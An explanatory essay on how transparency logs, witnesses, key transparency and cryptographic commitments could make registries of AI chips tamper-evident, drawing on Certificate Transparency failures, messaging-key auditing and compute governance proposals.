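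Treitz and Künnemann want to protect authenticity, which means that when a browser accepts a certificate, the authority has checked that its contents are true. Authenticity fails as soon as an authority is corrupt, so they ask for accountability instead. A system is accountable if, after any violation, the participants' evidence identifies every party whose misconduct caused it and never implicates an innocent one. They spell out the evidence as tests. Under one test, an authority is to blame if a certificate with its signature contradicts what the domain's owner knows to be true. If the signer is an intermediate authority missing from the public database of such authorities, the root authority that vouched for it is to blame instead.

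Plain Certificate Transparency passes verification in the Tamarin prover if both the monitor and the logs are honest. With an honest monitor but a dishonest log, Tamarin found a counterexample in which a corrupt authority issues a forged certificate, a browser accepts it, and the log operator hides the entry when the monitor reads the log. The monitor doesn't know that the forgery exists, so it has no evidence against the authority or the operator.

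Auditing the promises removes the need for an honest log. In this variant, browsers send the certificates they encounter, with the promises inside, to a monitor. If a certificate is forged, the authority's signature on it identifies the authority. If the log still lacks the entry after the merge delay, the signed promise identifies the operator. Tamarin proved that this works even when authorities and operators are both corrupt, provided the monitor is honest. A dishonest monitor could ignore a forgery, and nobody could tell whether it had ever received the certificate. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy in which the monitor gives the browser a signed receipt, which the domain's owner can later use as evidence against the monitor. With receipts, the proof holds even if the monitor is corrupt, though they describe the idea as a demonstration and not a worked-out proposal.

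Gossip gives the monitor less information, because browsers send it tree heads, not certificates. Suppose an operator shows a browser a tree head that covers a certificate, and later shows the monitor a version of the log without that certificate. When the monitor asks for a consistency proof between the two tree heads, the operator can't supply one, so the monitor correctly blames the operator. But because the monitor has never seen the certificate, it can't tell whether the operator was hiding a forgery or had dropped a legitimate certificate, so it can't determine whether any certificate authority did wrong.

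| System | Who must be honest to identify a guilty certificate authority | Can an honest monitor identify a dishonest log operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the log operators | No |
| Auditing of promises | The monitor | Yes |
| Auditing with receipts | None of the authorities, operators or monitors | Yes |
| Gossip | The monitor and the log operators | Yes |

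The value of gossip to a chip registry therefore depends on what its users want to find out. States could catch the custodian in a split view by exchanging tree heads, without showing each other any chip records. But they would need the hidden record itself to learn which company's transfer it covered and who had signed it.

The proofs rest on some generous assumptions. The monitor knows which certificates are genuine, which is realistic for a company checking its own domains but less so for a single monitor serving the whole web. The gossip model assumes that browsers have already obtained inclusion proofs, and no browser Treitz and Künnemann examined does this. They also take it as given that Merkle trees work perfectly, and they leave out revocation. Finally, the guarantee for auditing covers only certificates that a browser actually sends in. If each browser audits a certificate with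 probability p, and n browsers receive a forgery, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

### Chrome's audits

A browser could audit a promise by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but each request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Stark and Thompson (2020) rejected this method for that reason in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Chrome's design document. In their design, Chrome sends Google a sample of certificates and promises, only from users who have agreed to share extra security data, and Google looks for the entries in its own copy of the logs. This protects users from the log operators but requires them to trust Google.

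In 2021 Google planned to extend the audits to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites, according to *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021). By October 2023 auditing depended on which of three Safe Browsing settings a user had, a Chrome engineer explained in the thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). With enhanced protection, Chrome uploads a small sample of certificates directly. With the default protection, Chrome first sends Google a query that matches the promise the user saw but also others, so Google can't be sure which one it was. Chrome then uploads the certificate only if Google should know the promise and doesn't. With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing. Treitz and Künnemann found no other major browser that audits promises.

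In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), an exchange between a doctoral student and Chrome's engineers, the engineers gave the sampling rate for audits as 1 in 10,000. Chrome also stores its sampling decisions, so revisiting a site doesn't necessarily give it another chance of being selected. The engineers expected most users to make few audits or none, and a browser on the default setting can send at most three full reports in its lifetime. The privacy protection was also weaker than Google had calculated. Lehmkuhl pointed out that people mostly visit popular sites, which in practice narrows the possible matches for a query to about two.

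With p at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about a 1 per cent chance of detecting a forgery shown to 100 Chrome users. The attacker would have to show it to nearly 7,000 users for detection to be as likely as not. Stark and Thompson add that an attacker could evade the audits by watching a network to see who sends reports and leaving those users alone, or by blocking the reports for as long as the victim stays on that network. Even so, they thought the audits would have a good chance of catching attacks on large numbers of people and would make a secret attack harder. Joe DeBlasio, one of the engineers in Lehmkuhl's thread, said the audits aren't effective against a targeted attack but work well for catching operators' mistakes. The audits had recently caught a log called Sabre 2025h1 failing to add entries on time.

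Chip buyers could audit a registry far more thoroughly than web users can audit certificate logs. A web user encounters many certificates a day and wants to keep them private, but a company that buys chips receives a limited number of receipts, and the registry's operator already knows which ones. The company's software could check an inclusion proof for every receipt without revealing anything new. These checks would miss the collusive sale described above, where neither party wants the entry to exist. Somebody outside the deal, such as an inspector who finds the chip or a repair shop that receives it, would have to look it up in the log.

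### Why a longer list of operators does not help

Chrome's other defence is to require promises from more than one operator. Until 2022, one of the promises in each certificate had to come from a log that Google ran. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need promises from at least two different operators, neither of which had to be Google. The system no longer depended on Google's logs after this change, but two other operators could now hide a forgery together.

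A larger pool of operators does not make this attack harder. The attacker chooses which logs to use, so if promises from any k operators are enough, any k dishonest operators can carry it out. The honest operators can't help, because they never receive the certificate. A pool of N operators is safe only if at least N − (k − 1) of them are honest, or at least unwilling to collude. Treitz and Künnemann counted seven or eight approved operators, depending on the browser, so with k equal to 2, at least six or seven have to be honest, and in a pool of 20, at least 19 would have to be.

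Suppose each operator independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corruptible. A pool of seven would then have about a 4 per cent chance of containing at least two corruptible operators, and a pool of 20 about a 26 per cent chance. Sachde (2024) makes the same point without numbers in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*. New operators are still useful because they let authorities keep issuing certificates when a log goes down, and they may be more trustworthy than the existing ones. But to make collusion harder, the number of promises required has to rise with the size of the pool, and each extra promise means one more log has to be working whenever an authority issues a certificate.

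Sachde would address the problem inside the operator's own servers. A cloud provider would hold the log's signing key and release it only to an approved program whose source code outsiders had inspected. To misuse the key, the operator would have to collude with the provider and the maker of the processor, or find a flaw in the hardware protection, which researchers have done before. Sachde notes that the operator could also cheat while the approved program behaved correctly. On a machine it controls, the operator could submit a certificate, collect the promise and then restore the database to an earlier state.

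### Witnesses

Witnesses can protect any log, not just those of Merkle Tree Certificates. A witness countersigns a tree head only if it is consistent with the last one that witness signed. A witness doesn't need to read the entries, so it can run on a small computer. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses from an agreed list have signed it.

Witnesses make a split view harder to maintain, because an honest witness will sign only one of the two versions. Once a witness has signed the tree head that includes the transfer of K-003, the operator cannot give it a consistency proof from that tree head to the version without the transfer.

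Let n be the number of witnesses, t the number of signatures a reader requires, and d the number of dishonest witnesses. For a split view the operator needs t signatures on each version, or 2t in all. A dishonest witness can sign both versions, which gives 2d signatures. Each of the n − d honest witnesses signs at most once. The most the operator can collect is therefore

2d + (n − d) = n + d.

This has to be at least 2t, so

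d ≥ 2t − n.

If each version of the log needs signatures from seven of the nine witnesses, the operator needs 14 signatures to get both versions accepted. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least five witnesses must be dishonest and sign both. Five are enough if two of the four honest witnesses see and sign the version with the transfer and the other two sign the version without it. With four dishonest witnesses, the operator could collect only 13 signatures.

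| Signatures required, out of nine | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that would halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

If readers required only four signatures out of nine, the operator could get two conflicting versions of the log signed without any accomplices, by showing one to four witnesses and the other to four more. Requiring all nine gives the best protection against a split view, but a single witness could then stop the registry by breaking down or refusing to sign. This could matter in an international registry. If nine states each supplied one witness, any three of them could halt a log that needed seven signatures.

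Adding witnesses without raising the threshold weakens the protection, just as adding operators does. With t fixed at seven and 13 witnesses, the operator would need only one accomplice. With 18 witnesses and a threshold of 14, double the original numbers, the operator would need ten.

The threshold also depends on witnesses keeping a record of what they have signed. An honest witness that restores an old backup may lose its record of a tree head and then sign the competing version, so it has to count as dishonest. A witness that has just joined has no earlier tree head to compare against and will sign whichever version it sees first.

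Witnesses alone do not prevent omission, because the log can grow consistently without an entry that the operator never added. The reader needs an inclusion proof against a witnessed tree head, as in Merkle Tree Certificates, instead of just the operator's promise to add the entry. Together, the proof and the witnessing show that the entry is in the log and that the operator can't have given other readers a different version unless it had enough dishonest witnesses. The operator could still publish the tree head but refuse to provide some of the entries it covers, so somebody has to keep complete copies.

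### Log failures on the web

The recorded failures of certificate logs look mostly like accidents. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log's life.

| What went wrong | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| Entry promised but never added | 6 |
| Entry added after the deadline | 5 |
| Outage of several days | 5 |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 |
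| Data loss | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 |
| Compromise of the signing key | 1 |

Ten of these looked like cheating from the outside, since omissions produce missing entries and split views produce inconsistent tree heads. Ayer attributes none of them to intent, though he lists four causes as unknown and suspects a software design that issued promises before storing the entries. In 2016 one operator also used a real log's signing key for a test log, so the same key signed two unrelated trees. Ayer's count can't include cheating that nobody noticed, and small, targeted cases would be the hardest to notice. Failures can also take a long time to discover. Sachde mentions a log run by the Chinese certificate authority WoSign, where a year passed between a promise and the discovery that something was wrong.

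The only compromise of a log's signing key was at DigiCert. On the evening of 2 May 2020, attackers broke into the servers of its CT2 log through newly published flaws in Salt, a program for managing groups of servers. The machine that controlled the others was open to the public internet. DigiCert discovered the break-in the next day and announced it itself. Writing for the company in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) said that the intruders had used the machines to run other services and did not seem to realise they could reach the signing key. But DigiCert couldn't prove that they hadn't taken the key, so it assumed they had and stopped adding entries to the log.

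A thief with that key could have signed promises for certificates that were never in the log, and could have dated them to before the break-in. Chrome did not reject every promise from CT2 because, as O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, that would have broken millions of certificates. Instead, Chrome retired the log on 19 May. It still counted the log's older promises towards the required number, but each certificate also needed a promise from a log in good standing. A thief could therefore forge one of the two promises, but would still have to get a log in good standing to accept the certificate, and the domain's owner could find it there. O'Brien added that Chrome cannot tell accidents from deliberate misconduct and treats nearly all log failures as deliberate.

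A chip registry with only one log would have no other log to rely on if that log's signing key were stolen. Witnesses would also help, because a tree head signed with the stolen key would still lack their signatures. But a bare receipt signed with that key would look genuine.

DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed in 2021; the year in its name is when its certificates expire. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June, Ayer's monitor hashed the log's first 65,569,149 certificates and got a top value that didn't match the signed tree head. He reported the problem to the policy mailing list the next morning, and Google's monitoring had also found it. Ayer traced the fault to a single entry, number 65,562,066 (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). He calculated the entry's correct hash and flipped each of the hash's bits in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave the value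 that was actually in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before the operator signed the tree head.

DigiCert could not repair the log because it had already signed a tree head containing the error, and nobody can feasibly find a certificate that produces the damaged hash. Ayer's message to the mailing list pointed out that the affected promise can never pass an audit either, because an auditor would look for the correct hash. Chrome retired the log on 21 July 2021. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) stressed that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault. Existing certificates kept working because Chrome's rules meant they also carried a promise from another log.

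The damaged hash was good evidence of an accident. If DigiCert had secretly swapped one certificate for another, the two hashes would have differed in about half of their 256 bits, and nobody knows how to construct a substitute whose hash differs in just one bit. An honest chip custodian could use the same argument to clear itself after a similar fault. It would still have to close the damaged log and continue in a new one, and outsiders would need to check that the new log contained every record from the old one.

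## Key transparency: logs that can be checked while their entries stay private

Outsiders need copies of both logs to compare them record by record, and few companies would want copies of a chip registry to circulate. Even the eight records in the example registry show that Birch Labs keeps three chips in Singapore and that Alder Cloud has a site in Bergen. With a copy of a full registry, competitors could follow a company's purchases month by month, and a thief or a hostile state would have a list of sites.

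Certificate logs have had this problem from the start. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes how server names in the logs reveal which products a company uses ("citrix", "owncloud") and point to systems under development ("staging"). Attackers often collect such names before an attack. Symantec ran a special log, Deneb, to hide them. A company can keep its internal names out of public logs by running its own certificate authority, but *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) warns that anyone who broke into that authority could eavesdrop on all the company's traffic.

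Messaging services faced a similar obstacle. They wanted to let outsiders check their records of users' encryption keys but couldn't publish a list of their users.

### Key directories and CONIKS

WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage encrypt each message so that only the recipient can read it. The sender's app first asks the service's server for the recipient's public key. If the server returns an attacker's key, the app encrypts the message to the attacker, who can read it, re-encrypt it with the recipient's key and pass it on without either user noticing. The traditional defence is for the two users to compare a long number in person, which hardly anyone does, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*.

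*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed a directory in which each user's software automatically checks that user's own entry, while the other entries stay hidden. This approach became known as key transparency. Unlike Certificate Transparency, which needs monitors that read the whole log, CONIKS does not require anyone to read the whole directory.

A chip registry could use the same design, replacing the username with a serial number and the key with the chip's holder and site. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a similar hypothetical registry for land, in which anyone could look up a property's current owner or full ownership history.

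### Looking up a chip

Suppose a repair shop receives chip K-003 from Cedar Systems and asks the custodian who its registered holder is. The custodian has to prove its answer without revealing anything about other chips.

A key transparency log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, where an entry's position depends on the chip, not on the date of the record. If the position were a plain hash of the serial number, outsiders could hash every likely serial number and work out which chips were in the tree. The custodian therefore computes the position with a verifiable random function, which takes the serial number and a secret key and produces a random-looking string of bits, called the index, and a proof that the index is correct. Only the custodian can compute the index, but anyone with the matching public key can check the proof. (CONIKS used a simpler relative of this function.) Each serial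 number has exactly one valid index, so the custodian can't file K-003 in two places, under two holders, and prove whichever entry suits it.

The bits of the index give directions through the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. An entry sits at the first point where no other entry shares its path. With three chips and indexes of only three bits, the tree might look like this:

```
                   top value
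                  /         \
                 0           1
               /   \       K-005
             00     01     (index 101)
           K-001   K-003
      (index 000)  (index 011)
```

The custodian stores a commitment at each chip's position. A commitment is a value that hides the data it was made from but prevents the custodian from changing that data later. CONIKS makes one by hashing the data together with a random number. If the data were hashed alone, an outsider could hash guesses such as "K-003, Birch Labs, Singapore" until one matched.

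The repair shop receives the index and its proof, the contents of the entry, the random number, and an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes of nodes 00 and 1. If all of this verifies against the signed tree head, the shop knows that the registry lists Birch Labs as the holder and can ask why Cedar Systems has the chip. In the ordinary log described earlier, the shop would also have to read every later record to rule out a transfer.

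The custodian can also prove that a chip isn't registered. Suppose the shop asks about K-009, whose index is 110. The custodian shows that the only entry on the path beginning with 1 has the index 101. If K-009 were registered, the tree would branch there. The shop learns that some chip has the index 101, but not which one. A customs officer who finds an unregistered chip can use such a proof as signed evidence that it was unregistered that day, so the custodian can't later claim that it was registered all along.

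Serial numbers are easy to guess, so the custodian would also have to limit who can make lookups and how many they can make. CONIKS offers a stricter option in which the owner encrypts the contents and gives the key only to chosen readers.

### The owner's check and the auditor's check

Birch Labs' software would look up K-003 after every update and compare the entry with its own records. If it skipped updates, a custodian could transfer the chip to Cedar Systems and back between checks without being noticed. Checking one entry takes little data. Melara and colleagues estimated that a user's software would download 17.6 kilobytes a day from a service with about four billion users and hourly updates. A company with 100,000 chips in a registry of ten million would download about 77 megabytes of hashes per update, and less if it fetched overlapping paths only once.

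If Birch Labs finds a false transfer, it may struggle to prove that it didn't request it. CONIKS has the same weakness by default, because it lets users who lose their phones register a new key without the old one. Its stricter policy requires the old key to sign every change. A registry that required the current holder's signature on each transfer would stop the custodian from inventing transfers, but a company that lost its signing key could no longer sell its chips unless the custodian could override the rule.

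The owner's check covers only the version of the directory that the owner receives. In CONIKS, each tree head contains the hash of the previous one, and auditors compare tree heads to check that everyone gets the same version. The auditors do not examine what changed inside the tree.

WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023) explains that a user's new key does not overwrite the old one. The service computes a new position in a tree from the phone number and the key's version number, and adds an entry there. With each update, it publishes a proof that the earlier entries are still in the tree, and anyone may check that proof. Cloudflare, the official outside auditor, rebuilds the affected parts of the tree from hashes and signs the result. According to Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Cloudflare never sees phone numbers or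 keys.

In the chip registry, a sale of K-003 would add a second version of its entry and leave the first in place. An auditor could confirm that the custodian had erased nothing, without learning which chip had moved, but could not tell whether the sale had happened. Signal's auditors have the same limitation. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, explains that they cannot tell a false key from a legitimate update if the server adds it correctly. Only the account's owner and the owner's contacts can notice the false key.

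### Key transparency in use

WhatsApp and Apple introduced key transparency in 2023. When WhatsApp published its overview that August, users could check their latest key but not yet their earlier ones, so they could have missed a false key that the server had since replaced.

Apple gave more of the checking to the phones. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, they verify that the main logs have only grown, and they exchange hashes of the logs inside a small share of encrypted messages, a form of gossip. Phones can't detect every inconsistency, however, and Apple launched the system with only an internal auditor. It promised details of its plans for public auditing in 2024.

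Signal added key transparency in August 2026. Its app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits (2026), so a lasting split view would need the help of all three. But the app accepts a tree head if the auditors endorsed its history at any time in the past seven days, so a malicious server could show some users a different version of the log for up to a week before their apps warned them. With a shorter limit, apps would detect this sooner but would also raise more false alarms when an auditor was offline.

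| Service | Key transparency introduced | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Cloudflare, since September 2024 |
| iMessage | 2023 | None at launch |
| Messenger | 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Signal | 2026 | Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

The original CONIKS plan was for rival services to audit each other. Instead, Cloudflare audits three of these four services, and for two of them it is the only outside auditor named. In their March 2025 slides, *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi attribute the shortage of auditors to a lack of expertise, incompatible designs and the cost of working at this scale. They also describe incidents in which WhatsApp's log stopped publishing updates. The backlog made the proofs six times larger, more than Cloudflare had planned for.

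Scale would be less of a problem for a chip registry than for messaging services. Apple's log took in more than two billion entries a week, and Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger adds hundreds of thousands of new keys about every two minutes. A registry of ten million chips, each changing hands a few times in its life, would have fewer entries in total than Messenger adds in a day.

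A registry divided among several national custodians would be harder to build. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) found no adequate design for a key directory spread across several providers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has been working on a common architecture, but its *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) was still a draft in June 2026.

### Commitments that can be added together

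These directories hide names and contents from outsiders, but the custodian still sees everything. Companies might prefer to hide their sales figures from the custodian too, while letting an auditor check that the figures add up. The hash commitments in CONIKS don't allow this, because an auditor can't combine the hashes of 2 and 3 to get the hash of 5.

A Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, can be added to others. To commit to v chips, a company picks a secret random number r and publishes

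C = gᵛ × hʳ mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p, a large prime number. The numbers g, h and p are public, and whoever sets up the system must choose g and h so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. For any number of chips, some value of r would give the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about v. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, which gives a commitment to the total number of chips.

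In this example, p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9. Birch Labs sends Cedar Systems two shipments, and each company commits to its own figures.

| Entry | Chips (secret) | Random number (secret) | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch Labs, first shipment sent | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Birch Labs, second shipment sent | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Cedar Systems, total received | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The auditor sees only the last column, and checks the totals as follows:

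1. It multiplies Birch Labs' two values. 4 × 8 is 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23.
2. Cedar Systems privately tells Birch Labs its random number, 7. Birch Labs subtracts it from the sum of its own, 10, and gives the auditor the difference, 3.
3. The auditor multiplies Cedar Systems' value by h³. 2 × 729 is 1,458, which also leaves 9.

The results match, so the number of chips sent equals the number received. If Cedar Systems had committed to four chips with the same random number, its published value would have been 12 and the last step would have given 8.

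The companies must give the auditor only the difference between their random numbers. If Birch Labs revealed its own sum, 10, the auditor could try every plausible number of chips until one fitted. With numbers this small, a cheat could also find a false difference that made unequal totals match. Real systems make finding one infeasible by using primes hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent based on elliptic curves.

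A company could also cheat by using negative numbers. If it had received 60 chips, it could claim to have sold 100 and to have minus 40 in stock. Its books would balance, and it could pass off 40 smuggled chips as legitimate. To prevent this, each commitment needs a range proof, which shows that the hidden number is between zero and some maximum without revealing the number.

Even then, the auditor learns only that the companies' figures agree. If Birch Labs and Cedar Systems both leave out a shipment, the totals still match. If Cedar Systems records the shipment but then diverts the chips, it has to overstate its stock to keep its books balanced. An inspector could check the stock figure by asking Cedar Systems to open its commitment to it and then counting the chips in the building.

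### What outsiders can no longer see

When entries are private, only the few people who can read an entry can notice that it is false. This works reasonably well in messaging, because a false key harms the owner of the entry, who therefore wants to know about it. A chip's owner likewise wants to know if someone registers a false transfer of the chip. But if Birch Labs knowingly sells K-003 to a smuggler's front company, both parties are satisfied with the entry. When they check the log, they find the record they expect, and the auditor confirms that the custodian added it correctly.

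If a chip registry were a public log, a competitor or a journalist might notice that a company with no data centre had bought 4,000 processors, and ask why. Outsiders reading public certificate logs exposed Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 after Cloudflare's own monitoring had missed them. In a private registry, outsiders would see only hashes, so they could not spot a suspicious purchase.

CONIKS lets a service add dummy entries so that outsiders can't count its users. In a chip registry, dummy entries would also leave a government that wanted to know how many chips existed with only an upper limit. Pedersen commitments would help, because a dummy entry could commit to zero chips and leave the total unchanged.

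A registry could restore some outside scrutiny by giving export-control officials or foreign inspectors keys to read the entries. They could then look for suspicious buyers, though companies would have to trust them with the data. Officials who worked for the custodian's government might also ignore a diversion that served its interests.

The registry could also publish each country's total, along with the sum of the random numbers used in that country's commitments, so that anyone could check the total against the commitments. This would reveal a sudden rise in a country's imports without identifying the buyers, unless the country had only one or two large ones. Individual entries could stay sealed for a few years and be opened once they were less commercially sensitive. Journalists and rival companies could then read what each company had reported, but a smuggler's customer would already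 have used the chips for years.

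## Chip registry proposals and a sealed record of the chips TSMC has made

In proposals for chip registries, a government or an international body usually keeps the record, and inspectors are relied on to find false entries. The proposals focus less on the risk that the record's holder might alter an entry. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on a registry. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, would publish a single hash that commits it to its production records.

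### A directory for inspectors

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for verifying that nobody had trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would check a random sample of each owner's chips for traces of a forbidden training run. To draw the sample, they would need a list of who owns every chip, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory.

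An international consortium of governments would compile the directory. The consortium would monitor the factories, follow the unfinished chips through cutting and packaging, and enter each finished chip's number under its owner's name. If chips disappeared on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. The directory would also record resales and damage, and the consortium could investigate an owner who claimed to have lost many chips.

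Inspectors would compare the number burned into each chip they checked with the number in the directory. A match would show that this was the right chip and that the owner had not secretly resold it. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year, out of ten million worldwide, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within a month of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

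The same inspections would test the directory's accuracy. If 1 per cent of an owner's entries were false, 230 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the inspectors would draw their sample from the directory, so if the custodian deleted the entries for 5,000 chips, no inspector would ask to see those chips, and the rest could all pass. The number of chips leaving the factories would reveal the gap, but the consortium would hold that figure too. Shavit says that every government and chip owner must be able to trust the directory, but does not explain how they would detect such a deletion. With an append-only log, anyone who had kept an earlier tree head could detect it.

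### Registries for export control

Export controls gave governments a more immediate reason to want a registry. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 that would require people to report holding, transferring or decommissioning a chip. A year later, Sastry and colleagues listed an international registry among ways to give governments a clearer view of AI development. They also warned that governing computing power could leak commercial and strategic secrets.

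Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis examined a version of the chip registry that the US Bureau of Industry and Security would run. Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the Bureau could register most new chips by working with two or three companies. Later sales would be harder to track, because the US had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a transaction between them. Convergence Analysis suggested extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad, and threatening to cut off companies that did not report. It expected allies to object to the surveillance and described the Bureau as severely underfunded.

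Such a registry would probably record first sales well but resales badly, and smugglers often depend on resales. Foreign companies would also have to trust a US agency's account of what they owned. An append-only log would help them prove that the agency had changed an entry, but it would not reveal resales that were never recorded.

### "Tamper-proof" without a mechanism

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, published in September 2025, proposes a chip registry to help halt the training of dangerous AI models. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at the factory. A central database would record its owner, past transfers, location and declared purpose. A new international body would run the database, perhaps modelled on the IAEA or the satellite organisation Intelsat. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits and compare the entries with factory logs, customs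 papers and the purchase records of large data centres. Software would flag a chip that was registered to one laboratory but reported activity from another region.

The paper calls this database "tamper-proof" in one passage and "tamper-resistant" in another. It describes a mechanism for tamper-proof hardware, such as a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if someone interferes with it, but none for the database. Inspectors might catch an altered entry if old customs papers contradicted it, but only if somebody had kept the papers and thought to check them.

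The paper also suggests using "blockchain-based chip serialization" for the registry. It does not specify who would write to the blockchain, who would keep copies or how many parties would have to approve a new entry. These details matter because a custodian that ran every copy could rewrite the whole chain.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the November 2024 survey that considers a registry feasible in under a year, assumes much stronger opponents, namely governments prepared to spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. Countries would declare their data centres and count the chips inside, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of them is there. If owners could move chips unnoticed between visits, the inspectors could add cameras and perimeter controls. Cameras would not protect the regulator's database, which these governments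 would have good reason to attack.

According to the survey, millions of AI chips already exist, and nobody seems to have tracked them centrally. A regulator might therefore set up the registry within a year but take much longer to fill it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the feasibility study of April 2026, rates a registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The study takes the blockchain idea from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* without adding details of how it would work. It rates customs data analysis as already possible. Customs data could provide a rough check on a registry, using figures that the custodian does not control.

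The study also argues that designers of governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, because they can't realistically protect it completely against a determined state. This argument is about chips, but it applies at least as well to databases, where an append-only log reveals edits without preventing them.

### The identifier in each die

A chip factory makes many processors at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then sends the wafer to be cut into separate pieces called dies. A die can carry an electronic chip ID, or ECID, defined in the 2013 edition of IEEE 1149.1, an industry standard for testing chips. According to Cankaya, the ECID typically consists of the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. The factory writes the ECID during testing, before packaging the die, by blowing fuses in the silicon. Each fuse stores one bit, and a blown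 fuse cannot be reset.

An inspector can read the ECID without opening the chip's package by connecting a standard adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. Buyers can do the same with inexpensive tools and compare the result with the markings on the package.

A forger can blow more fuses but can't restore the ones already blown. Suppose four fuses record the die's column on the wafer and read 0101, which is 5 in binary. The forger can blow the third fuse to get 0111, or 7, but can't get 0011, or 3, without restoring the second fuse. Changing the number to 7 is still risky, because the wafer may already have a die in column 7, and an inspector who came across both chips would see that they had the same identifier.

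Restoring a fuse means stripping off the package with chemicals or tools, rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam and packaging the die again. Laboratories can then look for damage and mismatched materials. Cankaya suggests that they could also detect traces of the acid used to remove the package, but found no published study demonstrating this for tampering. Forging thousands of identifiers this way would be slow and expensive, though a well-equipped state might manage a few. A forger might spend less by wiring the test pins to a small added circuit that returns another chip's number, so inspectors would also need to examine the board.

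### Sealing TSMC's archive

Cankaya wants TSMC to arrange its archive of chip identifiers as a Merkle tree and publish only the root hash. TSMC would publish a new root hash whenever it added a batch of identifiers. The identifiers and the size of each batch would stay private, although TSMC could later show them to inspectors with security clearance.

The proposal responds partly to smuggling. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had used shell companies and false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. Cankaya worries that a TSMC employee could help such a network by deleting the records of diverted chips. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. Investigators found that they had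 photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens.

These arrests are only weak evidence that an insider could alter production records, because someone who can view records on a screen may not have permission to change them. Cankaya cites no case of this happening. But hashing even ten million short records takes little computing time, so TSMC could justify the commitment as a precaution.

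The following example shows how it would work:

1. In March, TSMC publishes the top value for its archive.
2. In June, customs officers seize a shipment of processors and read the identifier of one of them.
3. In July, an insider deletes the record of that die.
4. In August, investigators ask TSMC for an inclusion proof against the March value, and the company cannot produce one from the edited archive.

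The investigators don't yet know whether somebody deleted the record or the factory never made one. To find out, cleared inspectors hash the whole archive as it stood in March. If the result matches the March value, the archive is intact and the record was never there; otherwise, somebody has changed the archive. The investigators would still need a backup to recover a deleted record, so TSMC could make the commitment more useful by leaving an encrypted copy of the archive with an outside auditor.

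If the insider had done nothing, the inclusion proof would have shown that TSMC had recorded the die by March. This would have confirmed that the chip was genuine and helped investigators find its production lot. They would have needed sales records to find out who had bought it.

Cankaya also has arms control in mind. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a broader system for verifying AI agreements between rival states. Inspectors would need to know how many chips exist to tell how many are missing. If TSMC's archive listed ten million processors and owners had declared 9.4 million, the inspectors would have 600,000 left to find and would know each one's identifier.

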